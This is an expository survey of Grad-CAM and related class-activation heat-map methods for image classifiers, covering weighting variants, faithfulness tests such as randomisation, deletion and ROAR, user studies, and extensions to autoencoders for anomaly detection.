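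Averaging may still be useful where the derivatives are noisy. Cai tested both methods on VGG-16, where neither is guaranteed to be faithful. Grad-CAM had an average drop of 22.67 percent and HiResCAM 25.07 percent, where lower is better. When Cai darkened the highlighted areas instead of the rest, the probability fell by 38.68 percent with Grad-CAM and 35.66 percent with HiResCAM, where higher is better. HiResCAM is clearly more faithful on networks with one fully connected layer, but the evidence slightly favours Grad-CAM on other networks.

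### A finer grid

LayerCAM (2021) gives each cell its own weight as well, but only where the derivative is positive:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(∂y/∂A_k(i, j)) · A_k(i, j) ).

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes LayerCAM as a way of fusing several layers. At earlier layers, Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map brightens edges all over the picture. LayerCAM can keep the edges with positive derivatives and drop the others, which makes the finer grids of these layers usable.

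Draelos and Carin note that going all the way back to the photograph and multiplying cell by cell there gives the plain gradient times the input, whose maps are too noisy to separate classes in practice. Like Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM ignores negative derivatives, so it has the same difficulty in the example with fur and stripes, and Cai criticises it for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues tested LayerCAM on a classifier for 200 species of birds. It localised better than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.625 against 0.582. The two methods barely differed on the deletion test, which removes pixels in order of their rated importance. LayerCAM scored 0.023 and Grad-CAM 0.024, where lower is better. Cai's comparison doesn't settle whether LayerCAM is better, because it uses only layers at the end of the network, where LayerCAM's grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's.

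### Weights without gradients

All these methods depend on derivatives, which can be noisy or close to zero even for a feature map that matters. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, both from 2020, measure each feature map's importance by experiment instead.

Score-CAM enlarges a feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the places where the feature map is active remain visible. It then runs the classifier on the result. Zhang and colleagues define the feature map's weight as the score for this masked photograph minus the score for a black one. Cai describes a version that gets the weights by passing the scores for all the masked photographs through a softmax.

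Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero, without changing the photograph, and uses the resulting fall in the target score as that map's weight. On a network with global average pooling, the fall equals w_k · F_k, the learned weight times the mean of the feature map. CAM and Grad-CAM use w_k alone, up to a constant. If two feature maps have the same learned weight but the second has twice the mean, Ablation-CAM gives the second twice the weight and then multiplies that weight by the map's larger values, so widespread patterns count twice. Removing a feature map directly tests whether the score depends on it, but the finished heat map does not divide the score among the cells.

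Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need one forward pass per feature map, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50. Ablation-CAM could save some work, since removing a feature map affects only the layers after it. Cai puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet pictures on ResNet-50 at over 32 hours with Score-CAM and 30 minutes with Grad-CAM. In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) measured 4.036 seconds per ImageNet picture for Score-CAM, about 144 times the 0.028 seconds for Grad-CAM. Group-CAM, a later variant that masks the photograph with groups of similar feature maps, took 0.498 seconds.

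In return, Score-CAM reduced the average drop in their tests from 26.32 to 20.13 percent. This measure favours Score-CAM, which chooses its weights by multiplying the photograph by a map and checking the score, because the average drop is calculated the same way from the finished map. On the deletion test, Score-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM, at 21.13 against 18.23. Avoiding gradients therefore made the maps better at keeping the parts of the photograph the classifier relies on, but not at ranking the pixels whose removal lowers the score most.

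### Weights from axioms

The weights so far come from intuition and trial. The inventors of XGrad-CAM (2020) started from properties that a map ought to have. One is sensitivity, which requires the importance of a feature map to match the change in the score when someone removes it. XGrad-CAM averages the derivatives as Grad-CAM does, but gives more weight to cells with higher values:

α_k = Σ_ij [∂y/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)] / Σ_ij A_k(i, j).

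In the example with two cells, XGrad-CAM's weight is (6 − 4)/6 = 1/3, and the map has the values 2/3 and 4/3. These add up to 2, which is both the score and the amount it would lose without this feature map, whereas Grad-CAM's values add up to 6. But the second cell is still brighter, so XGrad-CAM measures the feature map's importance correctly but assigns it to the wrong location.

With global average pooling, XGrad-CAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM. The two differ on VGG-16, where XGrad-CAM did better in Cai's tests, with an average drop of 20.42 percent against Grad-CAM's 22.67. XGrad-CAM did much worse when Cai used the output of the last convolution in ResNet-50, before normalisation and the ReLU. Its average drop there was 40.03 percent, against Grad-CAM's 16.91. This is probably because XGrad-CAM divides by the total of a feature map's values. Before the ReLU, negative values can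 bring that total close to zero, which produces huge weights.

Cai's own account uses the Shapley value, a method from economics that averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join a game. It is the only way of dividing a total that satisfies four axioms: the shares add up to the total, players with identical roles get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and if two games are added together, so are each player's shares. Cai treats each position in the grid as a player, whose contribution comes from all the feature maps at that position.

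Calculating the Shapley values exactly would require running the network for every combination of positions, so Cai approximates the score as a linear function of the feature maps. Each position then contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which positions are added. That amount is the sum over feature maps of derivative times value, which is HiResCAM before the ReLU. Grad-CAM departs from the Shapley value by averaging the derivatives. Cai defends the averaging on the grounds that it preserves more of the feature maps' spatial structure when the derivatives are unreliable. The account also implies that the ReLU should come after the sum, as in Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, and not before it, as in LayerCAM, because a position has a positive Shapley value only if its total over all feature maps is positive.

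The linear approximation fails when positions work together. Suppose that the score is the product of two cells with the values 2 and 3. The derivatives are 3 and 2, so HiResCAM assigns 6 to each cell, a total of 12 for a score of 6. Cai's method ShapleyCAM adds a correction from the second derivatives:

weight = gradient − ½ · (feature maps × matrix of second derivatives).

If we apply the weights cell by cell, the correction in this example is −3 for each cell, so each cell gets 3. This is its exact Shapley value, the average of the 0 it adds when it joins first and the 6 it adds when it joins second. The standard version of ShapleyCAM instead averages the weights over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does.

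In practice the correction made little difference. On ResNet-50, directly before the pooling, the average drop was 13.85 percent for ShapleyCAM and 13.84 percent for Grad-CAM. The share of pictures whose probability rose was 40.17 percent for ShapleyCAM and 40.05 percent for Grad-CAM. At that layer the raw score is a linear function of the feature maps, so its second derivatives are zero and the correction comes only from the log-probability part of Cai's target score. ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes to process the whole collection, compared with 30 for Grad-CAM.

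The choice of layer mattered more than the choice between these formulas. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, switching from the last layer before the pooling to the last convolution raised the average drop from 13.84 to 16.91 percent. In Swin Transformers, image classifiers built mainly from attention layers, most of the methods did no better than random weights when Cai used a normalisation layer slightly earlier in the network.

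### The difference between two similar classes

Zhang and colleagues argue that the weights were never the main problem when classes look alike. A blue grosbeak and a grandala are both blue birds, and the Grad-CAM maps for the two classes on a photograph of a grosbeak are nearly identical. The blue body raises both scores, so a map of either score has to include it. Their method, Finer-CAM, differentiates another number:

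y_c − γ · y_d,

where c is the target class, d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. The weight of each feature map is then its weight for the grosbeak minus γ times its weight for the grandala. The body fades and the wings, whose colour differs between the species, remain. With γ = 0 the method is ordinary Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes. They don't need a photograph of a grandala, because the classifier's weights already contain the comparison.

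A probability map also subtracts the maps of competing classes, but it fades when the network is almost certain that the bird is a grosbeak. Finer-CAM still subtracts a fixed share of the grandala map in that case. The user can also choose which competing class to subtract, and a different choice will highlight different features of the same bird.

To test this, they covered the 5 percent of pixels with the highest values and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than its closest rival's. They called this the relative drop. The classifier added a new linear layer to the image part of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

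| Grad-CAM's result, then Finer-CAM's | 525 bird species | 200 bird species | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop (higher is better) | 0.174, 0.192 | 0.101, 0.112 | 0.055, 0.060 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.079, 0.076 | 0.024, 0.024 | 0.024, 0.024 |
| Localisation (higher is better) | not reported | 0.582, 0.629 | 0.561, 0.565 |

The relative drop improved by about 10 percent while the deletion scores hardly changed, which makes sense because the usual deletion test measures only the target class, while Finer-CAM explains the difference between class scores. Its heat maps are therefore more faithful to that difference, not to the target class score alone. The ordinary score is still the better choice for explaining why the network detected a bird at all. The change also works with other weighting methods, and raised LayerCAM's localisation score on the 200 bird species from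 0.625 to 0.682.

### Combining two kinds of map

Fusion-CAM combines Grad-CAM, which tends to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, with the broader maps of Score-CAM. It first sets the lowest 10 percent of the Grad-CAM values to zero. Then it multiplies the photograph by each map, measures how far the score exceeds that of a black picture, and uses the results as weights to add the two maps together. The same test gives a weight for the combined map. In the last step, Fusion-CAM merges this weighted map, L₁, with the weighted Score-CAM map, L₂, at every pixel:

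L = S · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) · (L₁ + L₂)/2, where S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|.

If the maps have the values 0.8 and 0.6, S is 0.8 and the result is 0.78, close to the larger value. For 0.9 and 0.1, S is 0.2 and the result is 0.58, close to the mean of 0.5. The result is never below the mean, so the rule favours broad maps.

Dekdegue and colleagues tested it on a random sample of photographs with ResNet-50. The table shows their results for ImageNet.

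| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32% | 61.19 | 18.23 | 0.028 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.60% | 60.08 | 20.94 | 0.046 |
| XGrad-CAM | 22.53% | 64.48 | 18.30 | 0.027 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13% | 64.90 | 21.13 | 4.036 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29% | 65.48 | 17.86 | 0.498 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25% | 67.12 | 19.26 | 4.219 |

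Fusion-CAM halved Grad-CAM's average drop and had the best score on the insertion test, which restores pixels in order of importance. Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps together was enough to lower the average drop to 17.96 percent, so more than half of the improvement over Grad-CAM came before the later steps. Fusion-CAM also sets its weights using almost the same measurement as the average drop, even more directly than Score-CAM does.

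On ImageNet's deletion test, Fusion-CAM was worse than Grad-CAM and took about 150 times as long. But it had the best deletion score on PASCAL VOC (25.67, against 32.63 for Grad-CAM) and on two of the four plant disease datasets. Fusion-CAM was therefore more faithful on some datasets, but much less consistently than the average drops suggest.

The figures are also hard to compare between papers. Grad-CAM's average drop for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 30.36 percent in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests, 26.32 percent in Dekdegue and colleagues' and 13.84 percent in Cai's. Cai made maps for the class the network predicted, while Dekdegue and colleagues used the correct class, and the target scores also differed. In the table above, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM have different results on ResNet-50, although their maps should be identical at the layer directly before the pooling. Either the tests used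 a different layer or the software departed from the published formulas.

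## Tests of whether the heat maps reflect the network, 2018 to 2026

An edge detector is a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output closely resembles some heat maps, above all those of guided backpropagation. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a heat map may therefore credit the classifier with finding what any edge detector would have found. To catch such cases, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests, which destroy what a network has learned and check whether the heat map changes.

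### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working back towards the pixels. They made a new map after each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. If a map stays the same after all the trained weights are replaced, nobody can use it to find faults in what the network learned.

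The second test keeps the layout of the network but shuffles the labels of its training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels until they matched more than 95 percent of them, but the networks did no better than chance on new pictures. If a heat map looks the same for such a network and for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how the correctly trained network connects pictures with labels.

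The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM's maps changed with random weights and broke up into more separate patches with shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. With random weights, their maps stayed almost the same at every stage and on every network. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation therefore adds detail that hardly depends on the trained weights, so the coarse Grad-CAM map is safer to use.

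An untrained network can produce a heat map that shows edges. One example is a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at positions where the filter's output is positive, because the ReLU blocks the rest. In an evenly lit area, the output is positive at all neighbouring positions or at none, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, it is positive at some positions and not at others, so the edge stands out in the map, whatever the filter has learned.

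For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the values. The pixels kept much of their original order when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they included them, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to black background pixels, so the digit remains visible even if the derivatives are noise.

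Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the verdict suggests. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness and pattern of two pictures patch by patch. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 were among those that changed least, along with those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which collects published results of the randomisation tests, accordingly rates the evidence for the Grad-CAM family as partial or dependent on the variant. It lists HiResCAM as passing the test with random weights.

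*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a clearer pass for a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from their leaves. Randomising the last stage and the classifier on top of it made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, and they no longer followed the leaf.

Even a clear pass proves little about whether a heat map reflects the network. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would also pass, because its pattern would change whenever the weights did.

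### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the pictures used. A picture from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, while a trained network responds to it because it matters. Both maps then correctly highlight the digit. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the middle.

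They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group of classes that included espresso and banana, the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 percent accuracy. Guided backpropagation passed this test, since its map for a picture of an espresso and a baboon marked only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for one without the extra training marked both.

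Yona and Greenfeld make a good case that an unchanged map is weak evidence against a method when the picture contains a single object. Their examples are weaker support for guided backpropagation. The additional training may have made the convolutional layers stop responding to baboons, and then even a method that merely reproduces what those layers respond to would leave the baboon out. In an earlier test, Nie and colleagues kept the same trained network and changed only the class, and the guided maps barely changed. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye and did not test Grad-CAM.

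Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two tests of heat maps. In one, they blurred the 30 highest-rated regions of each photograph, one after another, and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, but it does worse than both on the test that randomizes the network's weights.

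They blame the contradiction partly on SSIM. For two patches A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test records a large change. A method that printed fresh noise each time would get one of the best possible scores. The plain gradient, whose maps are noisy, gets some of its good score in this way. Grad-CAM's smooth maps get no such help, which may be part of the reason why SSIM put them next to those of guided backpropagation.

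The order of randomisation also matters. Starting from the top leaves the earlier layers trained for most of the test, and strong responses in those layers tend to stay dominant through the random layers that follow. For example, two units might have the values 10 and 1, and each get a random weight from the same bell curve centred on zero. If the strong unit contributes positively, the weak one contributes more only about 3 percent of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its shape even when the later layers are random.

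Binder and colleagues tested pixel-level methods, but their argument also applies to Grad-CAM. If only the fully connected layers of VGG-16 are randomised, the feature maps are unchanged and only their weights α_k differ. A cell where all 512 feature maps are zero stays at zero, correctly, because that cell contributes nothing to the score. In a ResNet, the connections that skip a block preserve even more of the original signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores.

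They accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they recommend the test only for detecting whether randomisation has any effect, since a larger change doesn't make one method better than another. That seems right. Their own comparison also has a weakness. On photographs with one prominent object, a map of the object's edges would probably also pick out regions whose removal lowers the score, so the good result for guided backpropagation doesn't necessarily mean that it explains the choice of class.

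Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for model parameter randomisation test) reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT gives up measuring similarity. It randomises the whole network at once and compares the complexity of the two maps, for which *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula

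(complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights.

One measure of a map's complexity is entropy, which is low if a few cells hold most of the importance and highest if all cells hold the same amount. If the entropy is 4 for the trained network and 5 for the random one, the result is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. *REPEAT* (2024) explains that a positive value is good because it means the random network's map is more complex. The near-uniform maps in *AgroVisNet* would do well by this measure. But entropy ignores position, so two maps that highlight opposite corners of the picture could be equally complex.

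Recent papers mostly use the test as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity*, for example, randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 as a complementary check and cites the objections of Binder and colleagues.

### Deletion and insertion

Unlike the randomisation tests, which alter the network, the deletion and insertion tests alter the picture, so they come closer to measuring what a particular output depends on. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both tests in their 2018 paper introducing RISE, which makes heat maps without gradients.

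RISE makes thousands of copies of a photograph, covers each with a different random mask, and runs the classifier on every copy. The heat map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by the target class's score for that copy. If the boxer's face is visible in most copies with a high "boxer" score, the face is bright on the heat map. Dekdegue and colleagues group RISE with Score-CAM, which uses the network's feature maps as masks instead of random ones.

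In the deletion test, software removes pixels from an image, starting with those the heat map ranks as most important, and records the network's probability for the class as the pixels are removed. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and a smaller area indicates a better map.

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
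|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Map 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.45 |

Map 1 is better because the pixels it ranks highest are the ones the classifier relies on most. The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so a map cannot score better just by being bright everywhere, as it can with the average drop. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used both tests and the average drop on 200 pictures of hand signs. Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.081 and an insertion score of 0.888, compared with 0.110 and 0.774 for Grad-CAM++. The average drop was 53.71 percent for Grad-CAM and 97.40 percent for Grad-CAM++.

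The study's explanation is that Grad-CAM++ highlighted only the fingers, while the network used the whole hand. Its inventors had designed Grad-CAM++ to cover more of an object, not less. The size of the maps probably explains much of the large gap in average drop, but the deletion and insertion scores also favour Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* also found a lower average drop for Grad-CAM, 41.5 percent against 61.6 percent for Grad-CAM++. Both studies are small and each covers a single specialised network, but they add to the doubts about whether Grad-CAM++ is more faithful.

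The main objection to these tests is that a half-deleted picture, such as a dog with black holes in it, looks like nothing in the training data. The probability may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels carried the evidence. The size of this effect can differ between methods. The plain gradient scatters its most important pixels over the picture, so deleting them leaves something like a fine pattern of black dots, while deletion with Grad-CAM removes whole patches. If the dots themselves disrupt the network's classification, the plain gradient gets a good deletion score even when the deleted pixels were not the evidence the network had used.

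*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, lists other choices that affect the result: how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the target score plotted in the curve is for the predicted class or the correct one. If VGG-16 classifies the boxer as a bulldog, a Grad-CAM map for "bulldog" should be tested on the "bulldog" probability, because a good map may do badly if the curve shows the "boxer" probability instead.

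### Retraining on damaged pictures

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a heat map for every picture in a dataset, replace the highest-rated share of pixels in each picture with a fixed value, and train a new network on the altered pictures. Then they measure its accuracy on test pictures altered in the same way. Because the test pictures now resemble the training pictures, a loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried useful information.

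The control is to remove pixels at random. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several of the methods performed about as well as a random ranking. These were pixel-level methods such as integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so the result is not direct evidence against Grad-CAM.

ROAR solves the problem of strange pictures by retraining, but it needs a new network for every heat-map method and every share of pixels removed, and none of these is the network being explained. Suppose the original classifier recognises boxer dogs by the face and ignores the equally distinctive body. A faithful map marks the face. With the faces removed, the new network learns to use the body and is just as accurate, so the map fails the test. ROAR therefore measures whether a heat map found information needed to classify the pictures, rather than what the original network relied on.

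The shape of the holes can also reveal the answer. If the map for "bicycle" always removes two circles, a network can learn that two circular holes mean a bicycle. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that later work found a fixed replacement value can distort results. This led to methods such as ROAD, which fill the holes with values that blend in better with ordinary pictures.

### Highlights where the network cannot look

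Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom of its input, so they did not have to decide how to remove pixels. Any highlighting at the bottom of the heat map must therefore be wrong.

Researchers changed VGG-16 by removing the last max-pooling layer, so that the fully connected layers received feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they set all weights from the bottom 9 rows of cells to zero and kept them at zero during training on ImageNet. Because the cells above those rows also draw on pixels somewhat further down, only the bottom 54 pixel rows, 24 percent of the picture, could not affect any class score. The network identified 66.5 percent of the validation pictures correctly with one guess, compared with 71.5 percent for the same design without the zeroed weights.

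For the test they made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the strip. In the first set they joined slices of two ImageNet photographs. In the second, an image generator drew one animal on top of another. They measured how much of each heat map lay in the strip by dividing the square root of the sum of its squared values there by the same quantity for the whole map.

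| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The square root makes these percentages larger than the share of the map they represent. A completely uniform map would score 49 percent. Grad-CAM's 22.7 percent means that the strip held about 5 percent of the map's total squared value. It should have held none, and in some of the published examples the second animal is clearly highlighted.

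The cause is the single weight per feature map, which Draelos and Carin had already criticised. For example, a feature map might have the value 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom, in a network that multiplies the top cell by 2 and ignores the bottom one. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives 2 and 0 to get a weight of 1, so its heat map has 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom and is brightest at the cell the network ignores. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own derivative, which gives 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom.

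Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that this happens on average in a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer, in which the weights from the lower half are zero. The weight α_k is the sum of the remaining output weights for feature map k, divided by the number of cells. These weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, so α_k does as well. For fixed filters, the map's value at any cell before the final ReLU,

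X = Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j),

is then also a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation s is proportional to the square root of Σ_k A_k(i, j)². The final ReLU removes the negative half, and what remains has the mean

s / √(2π).

This is above zero wherever any filter responds to the picture, and the calculation treats the upper and lower halves the same way. The rest of the proof puts a lower limit on the average of s over random filters. The limit grows with the brightness of the patch under the cell and is positive if there are more than 20 filters.

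The theorem describes an untrained network, so the experiment with the trained network is more important evidence. The theorem also applies to networks like VGG-16 but not to ResNets, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend their single linear layer by pointing out that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. At the last layer of a ResNet, all the cells of a feature map have the same derivative, so the bottom rows can't be cut off while the top is kept.

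HiResCAM's maps get a perfect score and are correct for the cells, but they are misleading for some pixels once software stretches them over the photograph. The maps are blank over 61 percent of the picture, although only 24 percent is out of the network's reach. The other blank pixels can affect the network's score through cells further up, whose windows extend down into that area.

### Planted shortcuts

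People often want to know whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, like the snow behind the wolves. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trained one network on ordinary pictures and another on pictures in which a small marker identifies one class. The second network scored 98.0 percent on marked test pictures and 63.0 percent on clean ones, so it used the marker.

On marked pictures, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the marker every time, compared with 96 percent of the time for the plain gradient map. On clean pictures, Grad-CAM's strongest point still fell where the marker would have been 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the plain gradient map. A map that peaks in the same place on almost every picture deserves some suspicion, and a reader would struggle to interpret a red patch on an empty corner. According to the textbook,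 however, this is a sign that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector. That may be true if the network checks that spot for the marker even when it is absent.

The experimenter also knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other colleagues trained networks that verifiably relied on a planted cue, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to a user who did not know what it was. The explanations, including heat maps, were ineffective, especially for cues without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest that a network relied on a cue when it did not. A red patch on a blurred background of grass would look the same whether the network was using the blur or the grass.

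This changes how to interpret the case of the doctors and nurses, in which Selvaraju and colleagues saw red patches on faces and suspected a bias that most people would think of anyway. Heat maps are much more useful for checking a suspected bias than for prompting the suspicion in the first place.

### Radiologists and other users

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues measured how well heat maps from seven methods agreed with outlines drawn by radiologists. The classifiers they used detect several abnormalities in the same X-ray. Outlines from other radiologists served as the human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected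 from its coarse grid. It did better when the classifier was more confident.

This test measures localisation, so a faithful map would score poorly if the classifier recognised a collapsed lung by the tube a doctor had inserted to treat it. The poor score still matters to a radiologist who wants help finding the abnormality, whether the map or the classifier is at fault.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) tested whether heat maps help people predict what a classifier will do. Participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions with heat maps, then predicted its decisions on new pictures that had none. A control group studied the same examples without the maps. The experiments had 1,150 participants and covered three situations. In one, the maps helped people notice that a classifier for wolves and huskies was using the background. In another, which involved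 a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet, people who had seen heat maps did no better than the control group, whichever method produced the maps.

A heat map shows location, which is enough to tell whether a network relied on the animal or the snow. When a network confuses two dog breeds, the maps for both breeds highlight the dog, so they don't show participants which feature led to the mistake. Colin and colleagues also found that standard faithfulness scores poorly predicted how much a method helped people, so a better deletion score does not guarantee that people will understand the classifier better.

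## Grad-CAM on autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers replaced the class score in Grad-CAM and related methods with a number from an autoencoder's latent code, a discriminator's output, or a statistic that compares generated images with real ones. These all come from networks that take images as input, so the maps can show what those networks responded to, but not how a generator produced the image.

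### A coordinate of the latent code

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, applied Grad-CAM to the encoder of a variational autoencoder. For each coordinate of the latent code, the encoder outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. Software then draws the coordinate at random:

z_i = μ_i + σ_i · ε, with ε drawn from a standard bell curve.

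Since ε comes from outside the network, z_i has ordinary derivatives with respect to the encoder's feature maps. Liu and colleagues used z_i as the target score in the usual Grad-CAM formula and applied it to the encoder's last convolutional layer. This gives one map M_i for each coordinate, and the average of these maps can serve as an overall map. In the paper's examples, the map for a given coordinate was bright in similar places on different pictures.

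The gradient runs from the latent code back into the encoder and never enters the decoder, so the map shows which regions of the input raised the latent variable z_i. Finding out how z_i affects the output would require changing it and running the decoder.

It is also unclear why a map should show what raised z_i rather than what lowered it. If a coordinate is positive for dogs facing left and negative for dogs facing right, we can reverse its sign in the encoder and make the decoder reverse it back. The new autoencoder reproduces pictures equally well, and its training loss is the same because the bell curve that training aims for is symmetric. But with the mean μ_i as the target, every weight α_k changes sign, so the new map shows only cells that the ReLU removed from the old one. The evidence a reader sees therefore depends on which sign the coordinate happened to get in training. Class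 scores don't have this problem, because a higher score always counts in favour of the class.

### Finding defects

Liu and colleagues used their maps to find anomalies. They trained an autoencoder only on normal pictures and expected an abnormal picture to get an unusual latent code. The target score was the sum of the means:

s = μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_D,

where D is the number of coordinates. In a test with handwritten digits, they trained the autoencoder only on the digit 1. The map for a 7 highlighted its top bar, and the map for a 2 highlighted its base and its rounded top.

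The sum is an odd measure of abnormality. Training pushes the codes of normal pictures towards zero, so a code of (3, −3) is very unusual, yet its sum is 0, the same as for (0, 0). The derivative of the sum also gives every coordinate the same weight, however ordinary its value. The sum of the squared means would be better, because its derivative with respect to μ_i is 2μ_i, which gives more weight to unusual coordinates. Reversing a coordinate's sign would also leave the map unchanged. Liu and colleagues also describe comparing the picture's code with the codes of normal pictures, but they used the simple sum to show their results.

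The maps still located anomalies fairly well. One test used videos from a fixed camera above a pedestrian walkway, in which bicycles, cars and wheelchairs counted as anomalies. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal pixel gets a higher value than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The usual method, which looks for pixels the autoencoder reproduced badly, scored 0.86. Grad-CAM scored 0.91 with feature maps of 12 by 12 cells, 0.92 with 25 by 25 and 0.89 with 50 by 50. The choice of layer made little difference here, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues had found that earlier layers gave worse localisation in classifiers.

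A larger test used MVTec-AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of objects and textures, some with defects such as scratches. The table compares the maps with the best of four other methods for eight of the collection's 15 categories. Overlap is again the shared area divided by the total area, here of the highlighted region and the marked defect. The best other method sometimes differs between the two measures.

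| Category | ROC area, best other method | ROC area, latent-code maps | Overlap, best other method | Overlap, latent-code maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelnut | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Cable | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Screw | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Leather | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Bottle | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Capsule | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Wood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
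| Tile | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

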